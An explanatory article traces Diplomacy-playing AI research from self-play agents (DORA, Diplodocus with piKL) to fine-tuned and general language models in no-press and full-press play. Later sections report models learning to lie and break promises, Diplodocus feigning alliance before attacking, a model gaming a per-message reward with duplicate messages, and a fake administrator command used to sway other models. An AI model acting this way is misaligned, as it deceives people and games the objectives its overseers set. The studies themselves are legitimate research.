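The score among SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0% after the late double-oracle step. Some of this gain may come from the additional training, since no comparison agent trained for another 60,000 updates without the step. Still, the agent had probably been missing good actions, and those actions helped even against opponents with human conventions. Training from scratch might therefore be able to score higher than DORA's 11.0%.

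A later experiment suggests there was little more to gain. For their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA with a larger, ten-layer network. It averaged 13% ± 1 in games against a mixture of mostly human-like agents, and 13% ± 3 in 50 games with people, where it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The larger network therefore did not lift DORA above an equal share of about 14%, although DORA came close despite the other players' unfamiliar conventions. The paper also found that DORA's play moved further from human play as training continued.

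Three Diplomacy experts each reviewed seven of these games with people, without knowing which agent had played in them. Their comments support both explanations. One thought DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do, and cited a game in which it played Turkey and repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another found that it often gave bad supports but also made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone."

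Mismatched supports can't explain blunders of that kind. Some may come from different attacking habits, because leaving a center undefended is safe among players who don't usually attack it, and others may simply be mistakes.

Two further measurements would help to separate the explanations. Bakhtin and colleagues inferred the foreign conventions from match scores. They did not count how many of DORA's supports matched another player's orders, a count Anthony and colleagues had made for their own agents. They also trained exploiters only for France vs. Austria, so we don't know how close the seven-player DORA came to an equilibrium. It held up in matches against the agents they tried, but a specially trained opponent might still beat it.

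### Starting from human games

If the outcome of self-play depends on where it starts, an agent that starts from human play should end up with more human conventions. To test this, Bakhtin and colleagues took networks that had learned to imitate people and predict the results of human games, then trained them with deep Nash value iteration, which is DORA's method without the double-oracle step.

The agent had two versions. In HumanDNVI, the policy network learns from the equilibria and proposes the candidate actions for the next training games, as in DORA. In HumanDNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), the original imitation network proposes the candidates in every training game. A second policy network learns from the equilibria, but the agent uses it only in real matches.

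| Agent | Updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Unlike DORA, all of these agents scored more than an equal share among SearchBots. The best reached 36.3%, while SearchBot with the same type of network scored 13.9%. Self-play can therefore greatly improve an agent without making it incompatible with human-like players, at least for a while.

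HumanDNVI-NPU scored only 3.2% against six copies of DORA, and DORA scored only 2.2% against six copies of HumanDNVI-NPU. Yet each agent is strong among copies of itself, and both learned by nearly the same method. They differed mainly in their starting networks and the source of their candidate actions.

Longer training lowered the scores. HumanDNVI-NPU fell from 36.3% to 28.4% among SearchBots and from 45.6% to 35.9% among DipNets, and both drops are more than twice their standard error. HumanDNVI also fell, but the drops could be due to chance. Anthony and colleagues saw a similar decline in their actor-critic agent.

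Drift away from human conventions is a likely cause. In the Burgundy example, an imitation network trained on games where people sometimes attack from Paris and sometimes from Marseilles will propose both attacks. Self-play can then settle on one, even if it is the one people use less often. If the human proposals are kept, actions that people almost never play rarely get onto the list, which slows this drift but does not stop it.

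Bakhtin and colleagues reported no matches between the early and late versions of HumanDNVI-NPU, so the late one may have become weaker in general, not just less human-like. They also reported the version that did best against SearchBot and DipNet as their main result, which probably makes 36.3% slightly too high.

A further test replaced the trained policy network with the original imitation network during real matches, but kept the trained value network. After 50,000 updates, this version scored 25.7% against SearchBots, compared with 36.3% for the version with the trained policy network. So the trained policy network helps during play by suggesting better actions than the imitation network.

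Using the trained proposals in training games has the opposite effect and lowers the score. After 100,000 updates, HumanDNVI, which uses them in training, scored 20.5% among SearchBots, while HumanDNVI-NPU, which does not, scored 34.3%. When a network proposes actions for its own training games, each small departure from human play makes the next one more likely, and the value network learns from positions that people would seldom reach.

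The agents that Bakhtin and colleagues retrained for their 2022 paper finished in the same order. Against the mixture of human-like agents, the version with fixed human proposals averaged 20%, the version that updated its proposals 15%, and DORA 13%. Fixed proposals preserve more human conventions but keep the agent from practising with the better actions it has learned.

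## Diplodocus: self-play held close to human play

HumanDNVI-NPU took its candidate actions from a network that imitates people, but its training did not penalize choosing the least human of those actions. Diplodocus adds a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty comes from piKL, a planning method that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with people, where they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

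### A price on unfamiliar moves

piKL needs an *anchor policy*, written τ, which is a network trained to imitate human games. Each player then tries to maximize

*U*ᵢ(π) = *u*ᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected score. The second term is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's mixture of actions is from the anchor's:

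KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(*a*) log[πᵢ(*a*) / τᵢ(*a*)].

The divergence is zero when the two mixtures are the same, and it grows as the player puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. The coefficient λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

If the other players' strategies are fixed and *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*, the best mixture under this penalty is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

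piKL multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that rises with the action's expected score, then rescales the products to sum to 1. A large λ makes the factors nearly equal, so the player imitates people, while a small λ gives the best action almost all the probability.

For example, SearchBot's imitation network gave a 62% probability to the Turkish opening that moves an army to Constantinople and 25% to the one that moves it to Armenia, while the search estimated final scores of 12.8% and 13.8%. If we ignore Turkey's other openings, the network's probabilities for human play become 71.3% and 28.7%. Armenia's estimated score is higher by 0.01, so piKL multiplies its odds by exp(0.01/λ).

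| Penalty weight λ | Factor for Armenia | Constantinople | Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | – | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.718 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The penalty explains the difference. A player who always chose Armenia would gain 0.7 percentage points over the human mixture, but would diverge from it by log(1/0.287), or 1.25. The penalty for that divergence is 12.5 points at λ = 0.1, far more than the gain, but only 0.12 points at λ = 0.001.

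In a real turn the other players' strategies aren't fixed, so piKL computes all seven mixtures together. It uses *hedge*, a relative of regret matching that gives each action a probability growing exponentially with its average payoff so far. With the penalty, the mixture on iteration *t* is

πᵗ(*a*) ∝ exp{[*Q*ᵗ⁻¹(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)] / (κ + λ)},

where *Q*ᵗ⁻¹(*a*) is the average payoff of *a* over the earlier iterations. The number κ shrinks toward zero as the iterations go on, which leaves the simpler formula above. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the anchor eventually stays below a limit proportional to 1/λ. In two-player zero-sum games, the average mixtures also approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within an error that shrinks with λ.

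### Predicting people and beating them

Jacob and colleagues found that moving an agent closer to human play in no-press Diplomacy does not always make it weaker. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it was slightly stronger than the same search without a penalty and predicted people better. Agents trained by self-play predicted people much less accurately. DORA's most likely order matched the human one 29.1% of the time, and HumanDNVI-NPU's did so 37.8% of the time.

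In a mixed pool of agents, the version with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for an agent that used regret matching with no penalty. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for the gain in human likeness is stronger.

Search also improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. For chess players rated around 1900, the best imitation network predicted 53.2% of moves correctly, and a tree search anchored to that network predicted 54.3%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, so a model that does some planning predicts their moves better than one that only imitates them.

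### One weight for the others, another for itself

Diplodocus changes piKL in two ways. First, it replaces the single penalty weight, λ, with a fixed distribution of weights. The planner draws a λ for each player on every iteration, because some people play by habit and others depart from it whenever they see a gain. Bakhtin and colleagues call this DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda piKL". In training, Diplodocus-High draws either 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low draws either 0.0001 or 0.1. If both values are equally likely, then in the Turkish example Diplodocus-High would predict the Constantinople opening 58% of the time and Diplodocus-Low 35%.

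The second change is that the agent plays with a lower weight λ than it attributes to the other players. In matches, both versions draw everyone's λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 while computing the equilibrium, then choose their own action with λ = 0.0001. The other players don't know this, so the planner doesn't model them as responding to it. On the first turn, the weights are higher and the agent plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

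Varying the two weights separately moves the agent between three kinds of play.

| Weight attributed to all players | Weight the agent plays with | Resulting play |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Imitation of people |
| High | Low | Best response to imitators |
| Low | Low | Equilibrium, with little regard to human habits |

The fight over Burgundy shows why a setting near the middle row is desirable. France and England each gain 4 points if France attacks from the province that England supports. If people choose Paris 70% of the time in both roles and both players have λ = 0.001, always choosing Marseilles is still very nearly an equilibrium, because the penalty is only about 0.12 points, compared with the 4-point reward for coordinating. The planner could therefore settle on the convention that people use less. If both players have λ = 0.1, the only equilibrium is for each to choose Paris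 about 74% of the time.

Against that England, attacking from Paris is worth 0.74 × 4 = 2.96 points and attacking from Marseilles is worth 1.04, so France with λ = 0.0001 always attacks from Paris. The high weight on England keeps the planner at the human convention, and the agent can profit from that convention because the weight on France is low.

An agent trained only to best-respond to imitation networks will rely on mistakes that people seldom make, because those networks blunder more often than the people they copy. Including some players with low weights in the model reduces this reliance. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a similar approach in Hanabi the same year. It first models people of different skill with a range of λ values, then trains a partner for them that also has to stay close to human play.

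### What remained of DORA

Diplodocus trains much as DORA does, with self-play games, the losses of deep Nash value iteration, one-turn lookahead and a policy network that proposes candidate actions. But it replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL, and both networks start from weights trained on human data instead of random ones. The anchor policy, trained on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, stays fixed throughout.

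The policy network also trains with a λ drawn at random each turn, so it proposes ordinary human actions as well as the stronger ones that a low λ favors. The value network then trains on the positions that both kinds of action lead to.

Bakhtin and colleagues dropped the double-oracle step because they found it unnecessary once the human anchor supplied enough variety. They give no match results for a version that kept it, but their reasoning is plausible. DORA's network began training with no information about which of 10²⁰ actions made sense, whereas a network trained on human games proposes mostly sensible ones from the start.

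The penalty also makes strange actions less useful for predicting other players. If people play an action one time in a million, choosing it with certainty at λ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or 1.38, which is more than the single point at stake in the whole game. The planner would hardly ever expect a habitual player to choose that action, even if a search had found it. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is only 0.0014, so Diplodocus itself might still gain from an action that neither people nor its network would propose, but it loses that chance when the step is dropped.

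### The tournament with people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. The team recruited them through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Each game seated one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew one player was an AI but not which one. Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and a new BRBot, trained by self-play methods to be a best response to the imitation network.

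Players had five minutes per turn. The team paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. Games ended at random from 1909 onward, with a 20% chance per year at first and 40% from 1913, so nobody could plan for a known last turn. The contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

The table gives sum-of-squares scores with one standard error, and ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

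| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 7 | 102 | 18% ± 8 | 8 |
| Human | 8 | 96 | 17% ± 3 | 51 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |
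| Human | 43 | −187 | 1% ± 1 | 7 |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games and another scored 29% in a single game.

The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the country a player drew. The country adjustment matters because playing France was worth about 100 rating points more than playing England, while only 62 points separate first place from sixth.

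Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share, and together they were clearly better than DORA. The tournament cannot show that they were better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, or even that they were better than BRBot. A lead of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance when each average has a standard error of 4 points.

Games among agents give a clearer comparison. In 1,000 games per agent against a mixed pool, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% on average and Diplodocus-High 28%, with errors of 1 percentage point. BRBot scored 18% and SearchBot 7%. But the pool favored Diplodocus, because five of the pool's eight agents also planned with DiL-piKL and so behaved much like Diplodocus's model of people. In games with people, the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was less than half as large.

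SearchBot would have averaged 30.9% in its 2020 public games under the same scoring rule, higher than either version of Diplodocus. The scores should be compared with some caution, because the opponents and conditions were different and the tournament had recruited experts.

### Why a human starting point was not enough

DNVI, the 2022 name for HumanDNVI, starts from the same kind of human-trained networks as Diplodocus but has no penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues trained both and tested them at intervals, using the same search settings in every match. They measured how often each policy network's most likely action matched the human choice in about 630 held-out games. They also measured how well a single agent scored against six human-like agents.

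As training went on, DNVI became steadily less accurate at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially and kept its accuracy high. The starting point does not constrain the agent after self-play begins, so the agent can drift, but the penalty applies on every turn of every training game.

In a further test, the team used DiL-piKL to choose moves during matches. It did little better than plain hedge when it relied on networks trained only on human games, but far better when the networks had also trained with DiL-piKL. So most of the benefit comes from what the networks learn in self-play. The value network learns what a position is worth when competent, roughly human players continue from it, whereas a network trained only on the recorded games gives estimates that reflect many more blunders.

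### What people saw on the board

The three experts who reviewed DORA's tournament games also judged the other agents blind. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", and another "very weak". Each expert received different games, which may explain part of the disagreement.

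Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives a fuller account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behavior by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and tried to take Scandinavia, which left its western border open to France. According to Zijlstra, most French players didn't attack because a Germany with fleets did not look like a threat to them.

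In another game Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered an Austrian home center, normally an act of war, but then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no help. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance, began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed. Diplodocus then "immediately launched a crippling attack". The supports worked as a signal because Zijlstra read them as a human player would, and an agent with its own private conventions could not have misled him this way.

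In the most striking game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. One of the blind reviewers had criticized similar play by Diplodocus-Low, saying it left its own position for "questionable adventures" and describing an England whose units had gone off to Portugal.

The high penalty weights that hold Diplodocus close to human play mainly shape its forecasts of other people. Its own weight of 0.0001 is so low that even an action people choose once in 10,000 turns is penalized by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Diplodocus can therefore make moves like these, which people avoid, provided it predicts that others will respond as people do.

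Zijlstra now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia more readily when under attack, and says this helped him match the bot's results for a long time in one tournament. He still won't copy its German opening, because it commits too much to one alliance. These are one expert's recollections of memorable games, so we can't infer from them how often Diplodocus did these things or how often they failed.

Cicero, which played full-press Diplomacy, reused piKL to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, with an anchor policy that also took the players' messages into account. Its language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, which is why Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, as Dharna and colleagues report.

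### Human-compatible play without human data

Other researchers have tried to reach human-compatible play without human games, either by removing the arbitrary choices from self-play or by preparing an agent for many different partners. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that these methods had some success in simplified settings but had not been shown to compete with humans in large ones. Research has progressed considerably since then.

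Much of this work concerns Hanabi, where partners depend on hints. *Other-Play* trains an agent so that its conventions cannot depend on labels that could be swapped, such as the colors of the cards. The designer has to specify which labels can be swapped. The method would not help much in the fight over Burgundy, since Paris and Marseilles have different neighbors and no relabeling of the map exchanges them.

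*Off-Belief Learning* restricts what an agent can infer from its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent interprets those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys little more than its literal content. At each later level, the agent interprets them as if the partner had followed the previous level's policy. Conventions can then develop step by step from literal meaning, and separate training runs are less likely to produce different ones.

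*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with ones that use human data. Each agent played 1,000 two-player games, scored out of 25, with bots that stand in for people.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitator, full data | About 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 |
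| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning beat every method trained on only 1,858 human games. The method closest to Diplodocus did badly, and the last row suggests that this is because an imitator trained on so few games is a poor anchor. With all 101,000 games, methods based on human data beat Off-Belief Learning. The comparison also depends on how closely the stand-ins for human players resemble humans, and Dizdarević and colleagues made them by self-play with the same kind of penalty as piKL's.

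Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, later tested whether a partner's choices convey anything beyond the literal content of the hints. They calculated how often each played card should fail given only the hints and the visible cards, and subtracted the actual failure rate. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content. For Off-Belief Learning agents, the gap grew from 1.6 points at the first of five levels to 21.7 at the last. A gap above zero means that the partner's choices carried information beyond the literal hints, so this was true even of these agents, which had never seen a human game. The size of the gap doesn't show how much information the choices carried, or whether the agents use the same conventions as people.

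Tests with people have mostly used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. *Fictitious Co-Play* trains an agent with a population of partners that learned by self-play, including partly trained versions that represent less skilled players. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varied the kitchens instead. Its agents trained only by self-play, but in so many layouts that they had to learn general ways of cooperating, and they worked well with people they had never played with. This directly challenges the view that self-play cannot produce good partners.

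Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two ideas. They found that varied kitchens alone had not removed arbitrary conventions. Holding an onion in the same spot, some of the self-taught agents moved left and others turned to the pot. Their new agent trained with a group of such partners and also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. With 73 people in two kitchens where it had never trained, it scored higher than five earlier methods, and the participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which exposes its agent to varied and imperfect partners, also reports good coordination with 40 people.

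These results are substantial, but none of the studies tests a game like Diplomacy, where partners are also rivals. A Diplomacy version of the kitchen experiments might train agents on many invented maps, so that they could not rely on habits specific to provinces such as Paris or Marseilles.

Driving is closer to Diplomacy in this respect, since drivers have their own goals but still need common conventions. The GIGAFLOW system learned to drive naturally and cautiously by self-play, without human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took nine separately tuned reward terms, so GIGAFLOW's designers supplied by hand some of what other systems learn from people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on the same ideas but fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. Among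 other faults, its cars relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as would be expected of agents trained only with copies of themselves.

Cornelisse and colleagues instead added a small amount of human data to self-play, through a KL penalty much like the one in piKL. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving, the agent was at fault in a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios, down from 2.1%. More data hardly improved this result. The cars left the road slightly more often with the penalty than without it. The other traffic was a replay of recorded drivers and could not react to the agent.

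## Language models as players

Diplodocus learned human habits of play from recorded games of Diplomacy. A language model learns to predict text of every kind, probably including a good deal of writing about Diplomacy. *DipLLM* tested how well such a model plays the no-press game after a small amount of extra training (fine-tuning). The agent, also called DipLLM, is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In matches where no agent searched ahead, it scored slightly higher than Cicero and far higher than DORA.

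### One order at a time

On each turn, a program gives the model a text description of the board that lists every power's units and centers and everyone's orders from the previous turn. The model then chooses orders one unit at a time, each from a list of candidates for that unit. The program adds each chosen order to the prompt before moving to the next unit.

In one example, Turkey has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support a move from the Ionian Sea to Greece. When the program prompts the model for an order for the fleet in the Ionian Sea, the model has access to the two support orders that depend on that move.

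DipNet also chose one order at a time, but a language model depends on this even more. The table gives the scores of a single agent playing against six DipNets.

| | All orders in one answer | One order at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Without fine-tuning** | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| **With fine-tuning** | 0.8% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning hardly helped when the model had to write all its orders at once. The candidate list may also have helped. In the Turkish example, it includes only six orders for the Ionian fleet, although the fleet borders nine locations and could also hold. If the other prompts are similar, the model chooses from a list that has already been narrowed.

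### An equilibrium as the training target

DipLLM learns to copy the results of a search. To create the training data, the researchers had DipNet play games and ran piKL's equilibrium search on the positions, with DipNet as the human-like anchor policy. The target probability of an action *a* is

π*(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*)^β · exp(*Q*(*a*)),

where τ(*a*) is DipNet's probability for the action, *Q*(*a*) is its expected score against the other players' mixtures, and β is 0.1. Diplodocus's planner combines the same two quantities but weights them differently.

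This target applies to whole actions, so the researchers had to divide it into single orders. Call the right-hand side of the formula the action's weight, and suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles with these invented weights:

| | Marseilles supports Paris | Marseilles holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris attacks Burgundy** | 6 | 1 |
| **Paris holds** | 1 | 2 |

The two actions in which Paris attacks have 7/10 of the total weight, so the model should order the attack with probability 7/10. If it orders the attack, it should order the support with probability 6/7. The product is 6/10, the target probability for the whole action. *DipLLM* proves that this works for any number of units.

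For a player with many units, the sum for the first order includes too many combinations of later orders to compute, so the researchers replace it with the weight of a single action from the search. In the example, they would use 6 instead of 7 for the attack from Paris. The replacement is accurate only if one combination has most of the weight. If ten combinations had equal weights, the replacement would be a tenth of the sum.

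Training then makes the model more likely to choose the orders in the sampled actions, with more emphasis on those with higher weights.

The paper also proves that piKL's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games holds for this target, but the guarantee is loose. If DipNet gives some action a probability of one in a million, the permitted error is larger than the one point at stake in the game. The proof does not cover games with seven players, such as Diplomacy.

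### What DipLLM takes from earlier agents

DipLLM takes most of its method from earlier agents. Its search runs for 256 iterations over at most 50 candidate actions per player, as DORA's does, and uses a value function trained by reinforcement learning.

DipLLM has no double-oracle step and, unlike DORA and Diplodocus, doesn't use its improved network to produce new training games. All its training examples start from DipNet's play, so it has little chance to learn from positions that only a stronger player would reach. The researchers name self-play as a next step.

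According to the DipLLM paper, DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. The figure is an estimate based on GPU use, because Cicero's developers did not publish the exact amount of data. It covers only the fine-tuning, not the text used to train Llama 3 or the human games used to train DipNet.

A direct comparison gives better evidence that the language model learns efficiently. The researchers trained both DipNet and DipLLM on the same new games and tested each against six copies of the original DipNet. DipNet did better at first, but DipLLM overtook it with 100 games of data and led by 6.7 percentage points with 500.

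### DipLLM's scores

The main test compared five agents, all without search, in one-against-six games. The table gives each agent's average against opponents from this group.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The ban on search disadvantaged some agents more than others. DORA's policy network is meant to supply candidate actions for a search, whereas DipLLM's training is intended to make search unnecessary. The results therefore show that DipLLM has the best policy network of the five, but not that it would beat DORA if DORA could use search.

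The researchers tested DipLLM against Cicero with search and report that a lone DipLLM still won more than a seventh of its games as they increased Cicero's search. In a further test, apparently also against six Ciceros, DipLLM scored 16.7% without search and 20.2% with a small search of its own. But without search it won only 13.1% of the games, slightly less than a seventh, so its lead over Cicero is small. It is clearly faster, taking only 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn.

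The tests did not include SearchBot, Diplodocus or human players. Most of the opponents had learned from human games, so it is unclear how well DipLLM would play against opponents with unfamiliar conventions.

### General models in the no-press game

DipLLM, a small model trained for Diplomacy, also played in a group with three larger, general-purpose language models that had no special training for the game. It scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o.

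Those three models are old, and their results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. There appears to be no published no-press match between a 2026 frontier model and SearchBot, DORA or Diplodocus. Such a match could show whether a model trained on text about Diplomacy also follows human conventions when it plays.

### A way for untrained models to play the full game

Recent tests of language models have mostly used full-press Diplomacy. In June 2025, Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* reported that the most successful models had learned to lie to other players and betray them. In August, Alexander Duffy and colleagues released *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which the AAAI artificial intelligence conference published in March 2026. The paper presents a *harness*, a program that describes the game to a language model and passes the model's messages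 and orders to the game engine.

For each unit, the harness lists all legal orders, the neighboring locations, and the nearest enemy units and centers to capture, with the route to each. The model keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with each power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Before giving orders, the players exchange private or public messages. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and eventually makes the unit hold if the retries fail.

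With this help, a model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game without any fine-tuning, at a cost of about $1.

In the standard test, the model under evaluation plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, one of these 24-billion-parameter models. It plays 20 games, with three rounds of messages per turn, up to the year 1925. Its score in each game is

years survived + supply centers + years left after a win.

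If France survives until 1925 with ten centers, it scores 25 + 10 = 35. If it wins in 1920 with 18 centers, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. A player who survives with one center still gets 26 points, but would get almost nothing under sum-of-squares scoring.

| Model | Average game score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
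| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better. But the top six of the 12 listed models were within about 3 points of each other, so 20 games are enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank the strong ones. The test also covers only one country and one kind of opponent, a fairly weak one.

### The effect of the prompt

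The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which wastes most turns. After three rounds of changes to the prompt to encourage attacks, that share fell to 24.1%. The final prompt included lines such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards." With that prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten before.

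Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* describes a similar change in GPT-5, which became a strong player when prompted to be more aggressive. A model may therefore score low because it was too cautious under a particular prompt, not because it couldn't plan an attack.

In another change to the prompt, the researchers left out the record of earlier orders. Devstral-Small's orders then succeeded more often, because the model tended to be influenced by the earlier ones. In full-press Diplomacy, a player can still learn about alliances from messages, but in the no-press game earlier orders are the main evidence, so the same change would probably hurt play there.

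### Training a model in the full game

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same harness to train Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning. The model played 128 short games in each of 25 training steps. It gained one point for each supply center it captured and lost one point for each center it lost, with a small bonus for holding more centers than at the start. It also earned 0.02 points for every message it sent during a movement turn.

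The model learned to send duplicate messages, which earned it points without having to negotiate. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues think the habit spread because writing diary entries is similar to writing messages. As training went on, the model also mentioned Napoleon, empires and royal titles more often. Training included no penalty like piKL's to keep the model close to its starting point.

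A second training run stopped improving. Unlike the model in the successful run, its model did not learn to use the command that ends a phase of the game. So an agent can fail in this setting for reasons unrelated to strategy or negotiation.

The researchers also added descriptions of ten behaviors from the successful run to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report ten games with each prompt and a 0.6% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. But 0.6% matches 20 games per prompt. With ten, the probability would be about 5%, so the improvement is less certain than it seems.

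### What a full-press score mixes together

A full-press score depends on how well a model chooses its moves, how well it persuades others, how easily others persuade it, and how easily its opponents give in. The no-press game removes the last three, at least as far as they depend on words. The prompt still affects the score, and so do invalid orders, which made up 6% to 14% of orders in the harness tests. A fair no-press test of language models has to control for both.

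Negotiation may hide a difference in how well models play. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was clear only in games without negotiation, and it shrank from 3.1 points to 0.65 when the models could negotiate. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because the reported probabilities imply a standard error of nearly 3 points for the change in o3's lead, which is larger than the change itself.

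Observers can also mistake skill at choosing moves for skill at negotiation. A 2024 analysis of Cicero, which *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites, concluded that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy and less through communication.

One experiment with the harness tested persuasion in isolation by replaying a single round of negotiation many times. A model played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played the other six powers, all of which regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model tried to improve these relationships by a prescribed method. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. The most successful method, at 31%, was a message that posed as a compulsory command from an administrator.

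This success reflects Mistral-Small's behavior as much as that of the model playing Turkey. A person would probably ignore such a command, so a model that gains allies this way in a full game may get a high score without being a good negotiator.

### What only the full game can measure

In the no-press game, a player can mislead another player through moves, as Diplodocus did when it supported Zijlstra's units before attacking him. But it's hard to say exactly what a player promises by supporting another's units. In full-press Diplomacy, researchers can compare a player's words with the orders that follow.

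The harness researchers measured how often four models broke their promises, using eight games for each model. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

| Promise | Lowest rate of broken promises | Highest rate of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% |
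| Not to attack, or to help defend | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 76.0% |

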